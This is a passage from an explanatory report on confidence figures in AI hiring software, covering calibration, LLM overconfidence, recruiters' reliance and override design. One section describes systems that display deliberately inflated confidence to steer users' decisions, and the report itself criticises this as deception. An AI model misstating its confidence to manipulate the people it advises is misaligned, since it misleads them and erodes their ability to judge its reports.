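Each group is half of the total, so the ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points. This average doesn't show that the 60% figures are accurate while the 90% figures, which a recruiter is most likely to act on without checking, are off by 20 points.

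The ECE also ignores the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus average accuracy. Here that is 75% − 65% = 10 percentage points. A system whose accuracy was higher than its average confidence could have the same ECE, but its overconfidence would be negative.

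The ECE can also depend on the grouping. Suppose 80 of the recommendations marked 60% had been right. The displayed confidence would be off by 20 points in each group, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 20 points. If the analyst put all 200 recommendations in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75% and the ECE would be zero. A vendor that quotes an ECE should say how it formed the groups.

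### Calibrated but useless

Confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated and still contain no information about individual candidates. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the average rate. If 60% of the people an employer hires do well, software that marks each of them "60%" has an ECE of zero. It gives A and E the same figure, so it doesn't help the employer choose between them.

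A system might mark half of the hires 85% and the other half 30%, when 80% of the first half and 40% of the second do well. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 7.5 points, but it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) make the same point with weather forecasts in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who is nearly always certain and right, but slightly miscalibrated on the few doubtful days, is at least as useful for every decision and more useful for many. An employer comparing products should therefore ask both how well calibrated the figures are and how well they separate good hires from poor ones.

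### Chance and thin data

A 60% chance of success can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, is chance in the outcome. For example, two people with the same record can take the same job, and one may get a good manager while the other's main project is cancelled. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data.

A single percentage doesn't show how precise the estimate behind it is. Suppose two people apply to run a warehouse. The first has managed warehouses before, and the software's data include 2,000 people with similar careers, of whom 1,200 did well. The second was a ship's officer, and the data include five such people, of whom three did well. The software displays 60% for both, but a standard 95% range for the underlying success rate is 58% to 62% for the first group and about 15% to 95% for the second.

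Collecting more records would narrow the second range, but it wouldn't remove the element of chance for either applicant. The recruiter's best response also differs, because rereading the warehouse manager's résumé will probably achieve little, while a work test could reveal a great deal about the ship's officer. People may also respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty, as *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found in an experiment on predicting health-insurance costs.

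Thin data is more likely to be a problem for people with unusual careers, because the software has fewer similar people to learn from. But an unusual applicant may hold the one licence that matters, and the software may have plenty of data about that licence. The software may also fail to detect that a career is unfamiliar and display high confidence anyway, so a high percentage doesn't prove that the data were adequate.

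An employer can treat limited data about an applicant as a reason to look more closely. Li and colleagues tested this idea on past applications to a Fortune 500 company. Among applicants with the same predicted potential, their model favored the one whose prediction was least certain. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of those it selected for interview, compared with 9.4% under the company's existing practice and 4.2% under a conventional model. The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 27% of the applicants their model selected and 32% of those the conventional model selected. The hiring rate for applicants selected by human recruiters was 10%.

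### Where the percentage comes from

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "will do well" and "won't". It usually calculates a probability for each category and recommends the most probable one. The displayed confidence is often that category's probability. It can be far too high, because common training methods tend to produce overconfident models.

Developers can correct a model's confidence figures after training. They take cases that the model wasn't trained on, compare its probabilities with what happened, and fit a curve that adjusts the probabilities to match. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The ECE fell from 6.4 points to 0.6 while accuracy stayed at about 81%, so the percentages became more reliable but the model was no better at predicting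 repayment. The correction required a large set of loans with known outcomes, and few employers have comparable data on hiring.

A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model in more than one way. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If it has to answer "A" or "B", the developer can read the probability it gave to each letter. Many companies don't give customers access to these probabilities. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem. If the model first writes out its reasoning and concludes "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, however weak the reasoning was.

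The simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. The reply is generated like any other text, and it may not match the information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal signal of whether it is right from the confidence it states, and reports that adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal substantially reduced calibration error.

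Whether an employer should use a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities depends on what the employer needs. In Michael and colleagues' comparison of three models, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how often the model was right. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, for small models, a measure based on token probabilities was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When asked simply for a percentage, those models gave a figure close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or not. An employer that runs a small model on its own computers could therefore see "95%" beside almost every candidate.

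### How well language models judge themselves

Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions in science, logic, reading and other subjects. The models' confidence ratings averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

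In the test most like hiring, the models predicted a stranger's future from a few facts. Given someone's sex and a minimum age, each model guessed the age at which they would die and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared the stated chances with US life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% chance for the one-year margin, when the true chance was about 10%, and an 81% chance for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%.

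Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, close to the true figure of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% against a true figure of 52.8%. The other models also gave confidence levels in multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers, so a displayed "85%" may be less exact than it looks.

Some newer models are good at judging how likely their answers are to be right, but others are not. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without inside knowledge. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it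 is wrong. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than the imaginary guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. A human volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but scored almost as well, at 0.105, because the volunteer was better at recognising which answers were doubtful.

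These results are a reason to test the exact model used in a hiring product, because neither a model's age nor its accuracy guarantees good confidence figures. They don't show how well any model would judge its confidence about job applicants. Confidence figures can be checked against answer keys for trivia questions and life tables for deaths, but nobody has a table of how often people like applicant A succeed in a particular job.

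### Why HR can't check the figures directly

Confidence levels are harder to check in hiring than in weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next day. An employer may wait a year to learn whether a hire worked out, and by then the vendor may have changed the model. The outcome is usually measured by a manager's rating, so a system can be well calibrated for predicting managers' opinions but poorly calibrated for predicting good work.

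The hardest problem is that employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) calls the selective labels problem. Suppose software gives 300 applicants a 30% chance of success. The employer hires six of them anyway, and four do well. That 67% success rate may not apply to the other 294, because managers probably chose the six for something impressive in their interviews that the software never saw. If the employer had hired all 300, anywhere from 4 to 298 could have done well, so the records alone are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 1% to 99%.

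Discrimination makes the records even harder to interpret. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants than for White ones. The employer then has outcomes for fewer Black employees, all of whom cleared the higher bar. Software trained on these records may overestimate how well other Black applicants would do. If managers rate Black employees unfairly, the software can instead underestimate them, so an employer can't assume it knows the direction of the error.

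### What employers can still check

An employer can start by checking whether the people it interviewed or hired did better if they had higher figures. Li and colleagues did this for interviewed applicants and found that those with high scores were much more likely to be hired. This check is worth doing, but it leaves out everyone the employer turned away.

Reweighting is meant to fill that gap. If the employer interviews only one in ten applicants with a certain kind of background, each one it interviews counts as ten in the analysis. The method works only if the recorded information explains who was selected. Li and colleagues thought this was realistic for their data, because the recruiters chose interviewees using much the same résumé information as the data contained and never met the applicants. It is much less realistic for final hiring decisions, which depend on interviews that the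 data barely record.

A third check uses differences between recruiters. If the employer assigns applications at random, strict and lenient recruiters get similar applicants, and the lenient ones let more through. The employer can use the results for those extra people to estimate how borderline applicants perform, but it learns nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiter would reject. It could interview a small random sample of that group, which would be cheaper than hiring them but would show only how well they interview.

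Some checks don't require data on outcomes. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés for 186 real job descriptions. In some pairs, one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more, and in others the two were equally qualified. The researchers preferred this to comparing software with human ratings, because recruiters also make mistakes and have biases. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant in 96% of the unequal pairs, but the models tested did not reliably decline to choose when the applicants were equal. An employer could also use such pairs to test confidence levels. When software displays 90% confidence, it should pick the better applicant about 90% of the time, and it should never display 90% confidence that one of two equal applicants is better. Real applicants are rarely so easy to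 compare, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

Rewording résumés can also expose overconfidence. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés presented applicants' skills without changing the skills. One small language model, Llama 3.1, reversed its choice between two applicants in 29.6% of cases, and another, Mistral, in 41.4%. If one applicant in each pair is better, every reversal means that one of the two choices was wrong. Each model's average error rate across the two versions must then be at least half its reversal rate, which is 14.8% for Llama and 20.7% for Mistral. If either model displayed an average confidence of 95% on those choices, an employer could tell without hiring anyone that the figure was too high.

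## How displayed confidence changes decisions

The argument for displaying a confidence figure is that people will notice it, read it correctly, follow the software more when the figure is high, and so make better decisions.

Suppose software displays 95% confidence on half of its recommendations and 55% on the other half, and both figures are accurate. Without the software, a recruiter is right 70% of the time on either half. If she accepts every recommendation, she is right in 75% of cases. If she accepts only the recommendations marked 95% and decides the rest herself, she is right in (95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5% of cases.

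That gain depends on her doing better than the software where the software is unsure. If the doubtful cases are just as hard for her and she gets only 55% of them right, the confidence figures don't help her. Nizri and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy that is consistent with this. Displaying confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's real performance, but that alone did not improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether people had information the model did not have.

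No published experiment appears to have varied displayed confidence and measured HR professionals' decisions. The closest work is Nair and colleagues' workshop on uncertain rankings, which collected opinions rather than decisions. Participants said that recruiters have little time for these decisions, which is a reason to doubt that recruiters would study an added confidence figure. The experiments below involve photographs, loans, ultrasound scans and moving dots.

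### Noticing the figure and reading it

People usually notice a confidence figure, but it doesn't always affect their decisions much. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

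People may also prefer to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to choose between using an AI fact-checker's verdict and doing more research. The screen showed the AI's certainty as a percentage, and participants could open the two documents behind each verdict. They said the documents were the most useful information, whether the certainty was high or low. But they had up to five minutes for each of eight claims, far longer than a recruiter can spend on each of several hundred résumés.

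Even people who use the figure may not take it at face value. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people handle risk, holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Nizri and colleagues use a standard formula for this,

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

where *p* is the stated probability, *w*(*p*) is the weight it gets in a decision, and γ is 0.71 for people in the United States. Under this formula, a stated 90% counts as about 79%, 80% as about 68%, and 10% as about 17%. The value of γ comes from a general international survey, so it may not fit managers reading hiring screens.

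People are also poor at noticing when an AI's displayed confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided which of three US cities a photograph showed, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

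Participants practised on 10 photographs before judging 30 more. In the first experiment, they practised without feedback. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave feedback on each practice photograph.

| Help during practice | Average displayed confidence | Participants who spotted the error | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
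|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| None | 70% (accurate) | n/a | 57% | 11.9 points |
| None | 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Label and feedback | 60% | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| Label and feedback | 70% (accurate) | n/a | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Label and feedback | 80% | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

Most people took the AI's wrong confidence figures for accurate ones and acted on them unless they had help. Most of those who had help recognised the error, but knowing about it barely benefited them. People who learned that the AI was overconfident adopted its advice less often than people who saw accurate figures, although its answers were just as good, because they had stopped trusting its answers as well as its percentages. An employer that warns managers that a system's confidence figures are ten points too high could get the same result.

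### Do better figures produce better decisions?

In those experiments, people with accurate figures gained about five points more than people with figures that were ten points off. Nizri and colleagues found no comparable benefit from calibration. They asked 150 people how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity based on rain forecasts, and 175 people how likely they would be to approve loan applications. Each person saw 20 cases, learned the outcome after each one, and rated their trust in the model.

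Calibration cut the rain model's average error in confidence from 8.9 points to 0.8, and the correction for loans was similarly large. But people's decisions tracked the calibrated predictions about as closely as the uncalibrated ones. Stated trust didn't differ either, except that people gave the lowest ratings to a version whose forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and actions. If a model adds ten points to every forecast, people may cancel more picnics, but the correlation can stay the same, since higher forecasts still go with more cautious decisions. Their measure could therefore miss the kind of harm that Li and colleagues found. It also doesn't show whether people made good decisions.

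The effect of displaying confidence also depends on how accurate the model is. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people sort distorted images into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three models. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best model and made no clear difference with the middle one. With the worst model, which was less accurate than people working alone, it lowered the odds by 23%. If people had been right 80% of the time without the display, they would have been right about 82% of the time with it when using the best model and about 75% when using the worst.

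Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst model's confidence was misleading, because that model was also the worst calibrated. But their experiment can't isolate the effect of confidence, because displaying it also revealed the alternatives to the model's top answer. People in the confidence groups saw all 16 categories shaded in green, darker where the model was more confident, while the others saw only the top answer. Someone in a confidence group who had chosen "dog" might switch to "cat" because it was the second-darkest box, which the other groups weren't shown.

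The analysis also adjusts for how distorted each image was, but apparently not for each person having judged 192 images. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, a few unusually good or careless participants could account for much of the difference.

The main study with professionals comes from medicine. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its probabilities as well, and finally with the suspected tumour marked. The AI was right 81% of the time.

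Compared with advice that had no figure, advice with a confidence level below 90% reduced clinicians' trust by 0.16 points and their agreement by 0.19 points on five-point scales, and they took longer to decide. The low figure may have made them more cautious, as it should, but software also tends to give low confidence levels for images that are hard to read, and clinicians would probably take longer over those anyway.

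According to the abstract, high confidence also "substantially increased trust" and led to over-reliance. The results don't support the claim about trust, because the increase was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The evidence for over-reliance is a 1.5-point fall in accuracy with high confidence, reported as statistically significant (p = 0.02). In the same analysis, however, an 8.7-point fall with low confidence is reported as far from significant (p = 0.675). It is very unlikely that both are right, so the table probably contains a mistake. Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so practice, fatigue and the extra information on later screens could all have affected the results.

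*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a more encouraging medical study, by Tschandl and colleagues in 2020, as evidence that AI help improves diagnosis more when it includes confidence scores.

### Learning what the figure means

A badly calibrated confidence figure does less harm if people learn to correct for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this. Its 200 participants, recruited online, each completed 50 rounds. In each round, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer for which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. The participant judged whether the answer was right and was immediately told whether it was.

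Participants could not work out the answer from the dots, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half of the time, so they could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence meant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
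| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI quickly learned to doubt its wrong answers. They believed 62% of them in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people translate the displayed confidence, *c*, into their own estimate, *v*, of the chance that the AI is right:

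log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the displayed figure. Someone who takes every figure at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60, so they read a displayed 50% as about 65%. In the overconfident group, *b* fell to −1.9 and *w* rose to roughly 2.8 by the last round. With those averages, a participant would start out reading a displayed 60% as about a 70% chance that the AI was right, and end up reading it as about a 32% chance.

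After each round, the model changes *b* by a learning rate multiplied by the person's error in predicting whether the AI would be right. In the overconfident group, the rate was 0.46 when the AI was wrong and 0.29 when it was right, so *b* changed most when people were confident in the AI and it was wrong. For example, a person who gave the AI an 80% chance of being right would lower *b* by 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.37 after seeing it fail.

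Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn (they got no more than 60% right in the last 20 rounds), compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these people were mostly ignoring the figure instead of treating high confidence as a warning. Something similar could happen in hiring if software gives its highest confidence scores to applicants who copied phrases from the job advert, and those applicants turn out to be worse than average.

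The task was also unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew exactly how to read the confidence figures could have been right 97% of the time, and hiring software is unlikely to separate good recommendations from bad ones that reliably.

Recruiters rarely get the feedback that made this learning possible. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, and feedback in hiring is usually both. A recruiter who fills 25 jobs a year and hears how each hire is doing after a year would need three years to collect the 50 outcomes that participants saw in about nine minutes.

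She also gets feedback only on the people she hires. If she mostly hires people marked 90%, she can see when too many of them perform poorly, but she is unlikely to find out that people marked 40% would have done well. She can therefore learn to correct for an overconfident system, but hardly at all for an underconfident one.

An employer can speed this up with practice files that have agreed answers, as Dell'Acqua did with his freelance recruiters. People may also learn more from seeing results than from the confidence figure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced whether people believed an AI's answers, but the accuracy they had seen had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

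### The figure can change people's confidence in themselves

Whether people accept advice depends partly on how sure they are of their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people solving visual puzzles adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Relying on the AI more when less confident makes sense if people can tell when they are likely to be right, but seeing the AI's confidence level can make that harder to judge.

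Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and stated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, while participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

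Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence while they worked with it. They stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each question, so they weren't simply adopting its view of that question. The shift persisted, though more weakly, after the AI was removed. It also occurred among people who only watched the AI decide. Feedback on whether answers were right reduced the shift.

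During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI but already more confident than their accuracy justified, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Before they worked with the AI, the more confident participants were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17). Afterwards, confidence and accuracy were no longer detectably related.

Every participant worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, so some of the change may have happened anyway over 120 similar questions. The finding still matters for HR because a manager who sees "85%" and "90%" for months could become surer of her own judgement and override the software when she shouldn't. This risk exists as well as the usual worry that high displayed confidence makes people defer to the software.

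### Numbers, words, colours and reasons

Most of these experiments showed confidence as a percentage, but *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* compared decimal numbers with traffic-light colours. 104 people answered ten customer-service emails by choosing from replies that an AI had ranked. The two formats were equally demanding to use, but people's performance differed between them when the AI made errors. Employers should therefore test a format on cases where the software is wrong, since one that works well on ordinary cases may not help people catch mistakes.

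Colours have the same drawback as score bands. If green starts at 80%, 79% looks very different from 80%, while 99% looks the same. Colours also suggest a verdict, so a red light meant to show low confidence in the software's assessment of an applicant could easily be read as advice to reject them. A participant in Nair and colleagues' workshop feared this confusion even without colours.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reviews research in which verbal hedges made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong recommendations than on right ones. If software opens every summary with "I may be mistaken, but", a recruiter can't use the hedge to decide which summaries to check.

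A display can also explain why a prediction is uncertain. Asrzad and colleagues showed 240 people predictions of health-insurance costs, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements attributed the uncertainty to randomness in the data and others to gaps in what the model had learned. Both kinds of statement reduced reliance on the predictions, but those citing randomness reduced it more. Participants also found the system somewhat more useful and satisfying when it displayed uncertainty.

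That pattern could be the opposite of what a recruiter needs. She has more reason to question a recommendation when the software has seen few people like the applicant than when the outcome depends mostly on chance, because her own checks are more likely to help.

### Changing the figure to improve the decision

If people misread accurate confidence figures, a designer could display inaccurate ones that lead to better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move the slider.

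In an initial round, people changed their response only about half of the time after seeing advice. The researchers used these data to build a model of how people respond, then searched for the distortion of the AI's confidence that would do most for final answers. The distortion has the form

log-odds displayed = α × original log-odds + β,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A larger β raises the lowest confidence the system ever displays. For example, if α and β are both 1, the system displays 50% as 73%, 60% as 80% and 75% as 89%. The recommended answer stays the same.

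The inflated confidence figures improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks in the United States. With new participants in Britain, they raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings, by 1.7 points for cities, and by 5.2 points overall.

Nizri and colleagues propose a correction with a similar purpose, based on prospect theory. It reverses the theory's weighting formula so that people give the real probability its true weight when they decide. A real 80% is shown as slightly more than 90%, and a real 10% as about 5%. In both the rain and the loan experiments, people's decisions followed the corrected figures more closely than those that were only calibrated. Part of this effect may be mechanical, because the correction pushes figures towards the extremes and people respond more consistently to larger differences.

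There is a reasonable case for such changes in HR. People can lose much of the benefit of accurate software by overriding it, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did. If a recruiter treats an accurate 80% as if it were 68%, she is in practice misled, and qualified applicants may miss interviews as a result. A different figure that led her to the right decision would arguably serve her and the applicants better.

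But the benefit depends on the software being clearly better than the person. The advice on paintings was 90% accurate and unaided people only 64%, so almost anything that made them follow it would have helped. In the city-photograph experiments by Li and colleagues, where the AI was 70% accurate and people 65%, overstating the AI's confidence reduced the gain from its advice. An employer usually can't check which hiring decisions were correct, so it can't tell whether its software is much more accurate than its staff or only slightly.

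The weighting formula describes how much a probability counts in a decision, so it also doesn't show that people misunderstand the figures. A manager can know that 80% means four in five and still want a second interview, because a bad hire would set her team back a year. Displaying 91% instead to get her to skip that interview would override her attitude to risk without telling her.

She also has to answer for the decision. If a rejected employee asks why a colleague got the promotion, and she replies that the system was 91% sure, she is passing on a falsehood that somebody else designed. The false figures would also mislead employers who use them to screen applicants. An employer that interviews everyone marked 90% or more would include people whose real figure was about 80%, and an applicant with a real 10% chance would be shown as having a 5% chance.

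Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow well-meant manipulation of this kind or require displayed confidence to match accuracy. One problem with allowing it is that a vendor gains when customers follow its recommendations more often, even if the customers' decisions don't improve. Customers couldn't tell whether a confidence figure had been inflated to improve their decisions or to increase sales.

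Disclosing the adjustment would address the deception but might also remove the benefit. The people who learned that their AI was overconfident adopted its advice 46% of the time, compared with 70% for those who didn't know. Even without disclosure, people who get feedback can learn to discount inflated figures, as Li and Steyvers' participants did, and the designer would then have to inflate them further.

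If an employer thinks its managers give too little weight to an accurate 80% confidence rating, it could show them how often such recommendations have proved right, where outcomes are known, rather than exaggerate the rating. For software that assigns jobs to pay grades, the screen could add that the grading committee agreed with 80 of the last 100 recommendations marked 80%. The employer could show that sentence to half of its managers and compare how often each group follows recommendations that the committee later confirms, and how often each group follows recommendations that the committee later rejects.

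## Making overrides easy or hard

Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while disagreeing requires a form, a written reason and a director's approval. An employer might create that difference in effort on purpose, to stop managers from overriding good recommendations, or by accident when designing the form. Whether it improves decisions depends on whether the overrides it prevents would have been mistakes.

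### Overrides and workarounds

Managers can override a recommendation openly or get the result they want in other ways, and these methods leave different records. Suppose the software recommends candidate A, who scored 84, but the manager wants candidate C, who scored 80.

| What the manager does | Example | Entry in the employer's log |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the recommendation | Chooses C and leaves the scores alone | Recommended A, chose C |
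| Edits the score | Changes C's score from 80 to 86 | Recommended C, chose C |
| Changes the inputs | Enters eight years of experience for C instead of five | Recommended C, chose C |
| Ignores the tool | Chooses C without looking at the recommendation | Recommended A, chose C |

When a manager disagrees with a recommendation and edits a score or an input, her disagreement can look like agreement in the log. If a manager chooses a different option without considering the recommendation, the log entry is the same as for an override. If she happens to choose the recommended option, she appears to have followed the recommendation.

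Some changes to inputs are legitimate. If the software misread C's CV and missed three years of experience, correcting it is better than overriding the recommendation, because the correction also helps the next person who uses the file. An employer can allow such corrections and still keep an accurate record by storing the old and new values and the recommendations before and after the change.

Blocking overrides can drive people to workarounds. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and colleagues in which loan officers mainly entered information into an AI system and told applicants its decision. The officers began to manipulate the information to influence the result. Similarly, a manager who can't change a recommended 3% raise might inflate the performance rating behind it. The false rating would stay in the employee's file and could affect later promotions.

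### What disagreement costs

Extra clicks are the smallest obstacle to an override, for example when the other candidates are on a second screen. Having to write a reason takes longer and gives others something to criticise. A second signature adds a delay, and the manager has to persuade someone who may not have read the applications.

Time targets make all of these burdens heavier. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent roughly 20 seconds on each application. At that pace, 200 applications take about 67 minutes. Overriding 15 recommendations would add another 30 minutes if each written reason took two minutes.

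A record of who disagreed takes none of the manager's time but may deter her more than the form does. If she hires C against the recommendation and C fails, the record shows that she made that choice, whereas if she hires A and A fails, she can say she followed the software. She therefore risks more blame for hiring C, even if both choices were equally reasonable.

Employers can also make accepting a recommendation take more effort. They could ask managers to name the evidence that supports a recommendation before accepting it, or require a reason for every decision, whether managers accept or override. They could also send a random sample of accepted recommendations to a second reader. A simpler step is to leave both buttons unselected, so that "accept" is not the default.

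### When overrides improve accuracy

Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations about whether to interview someone, and 80 are right. A manager overrides 15 of the 100. With only two possible answers, each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong decision.

| How she chooses the 15 | Errors corrected | Good recommendations spoiled | Final decisions that are right |
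|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Badly | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| At random | 3 | 12 | 71 |

She improves on the software only if more than half of her overrides are right. Only one recommendation in five is wrong, so overrides picked at random would be right 20% of the time. To match the software, she has to be right two and a half times as often as that.

The break-even point moves if one kind of mistake matters more than the other. Suppose the employer values interviewing a suitable applicant nine times as much as avoiding a wasted interview. Adding an applicant whom the software rejected is then worthwhile if the applicant has more than a 10% chance of being suitable. Removing one whom the software recommended is worthwhile only if the manager is more than 90% sure the applicant is unsuitable. This employer could let managers add people to the interview list with one click but ask for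 a reason when they remove someone.

When choosing one person from several, a manager who replaces the recommended candidate with another may be right that the first was the wrong choice, but the replacement may be wrong too.

The same arithmetic applies to making overrides harder. Suppose the manager who chose well now has to write a reason for each override, and she makes 10 instead of 15. If the five she drops are the five bad ones, 90 of her decisions will be right. If she drops five good ones, 80 will be right. If the requirement discourages good and bad overrides in the same proportion, about 83 will be right, down from 85.

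She will probably drop the overrides she is least sure about, but those aren't necessarily the wrong ones. Suppose she used to override whenever she thought the software was more likely wrong than right, and now does so only when she is at least 70% sure it is wrong. If her confidence is accurate, the overrides she drops would have been right about 60% of the time, so the form makes her decisions worse. If she is overconfident and those overrides would have been right only 35% of the time, the form helps.

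### The case for restricting overrides

Psychologists have long compared mechanical judgement, which uses a fixed formula to combine information about a person, with holistic judgement, in which the decision-maker combines it in their head. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies comparing the two methods in hiring and education. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and actual outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

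| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The human judges were often experts who knew the job and the organisation, and many had information that the formula didn't use. A formula tends to look more accurate on the data researchers used to build it than on new people. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a broader review of health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

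Inconsistency explains part of the gap. A manager might hold a patchy work history against one applicant and overlook it in another who interviewed well. Kuncel and colleagues describe earlier research in which a formula built from a person's own past judgements predicted better than the person did. The formula used the person's priorities but applied them the same way every time.

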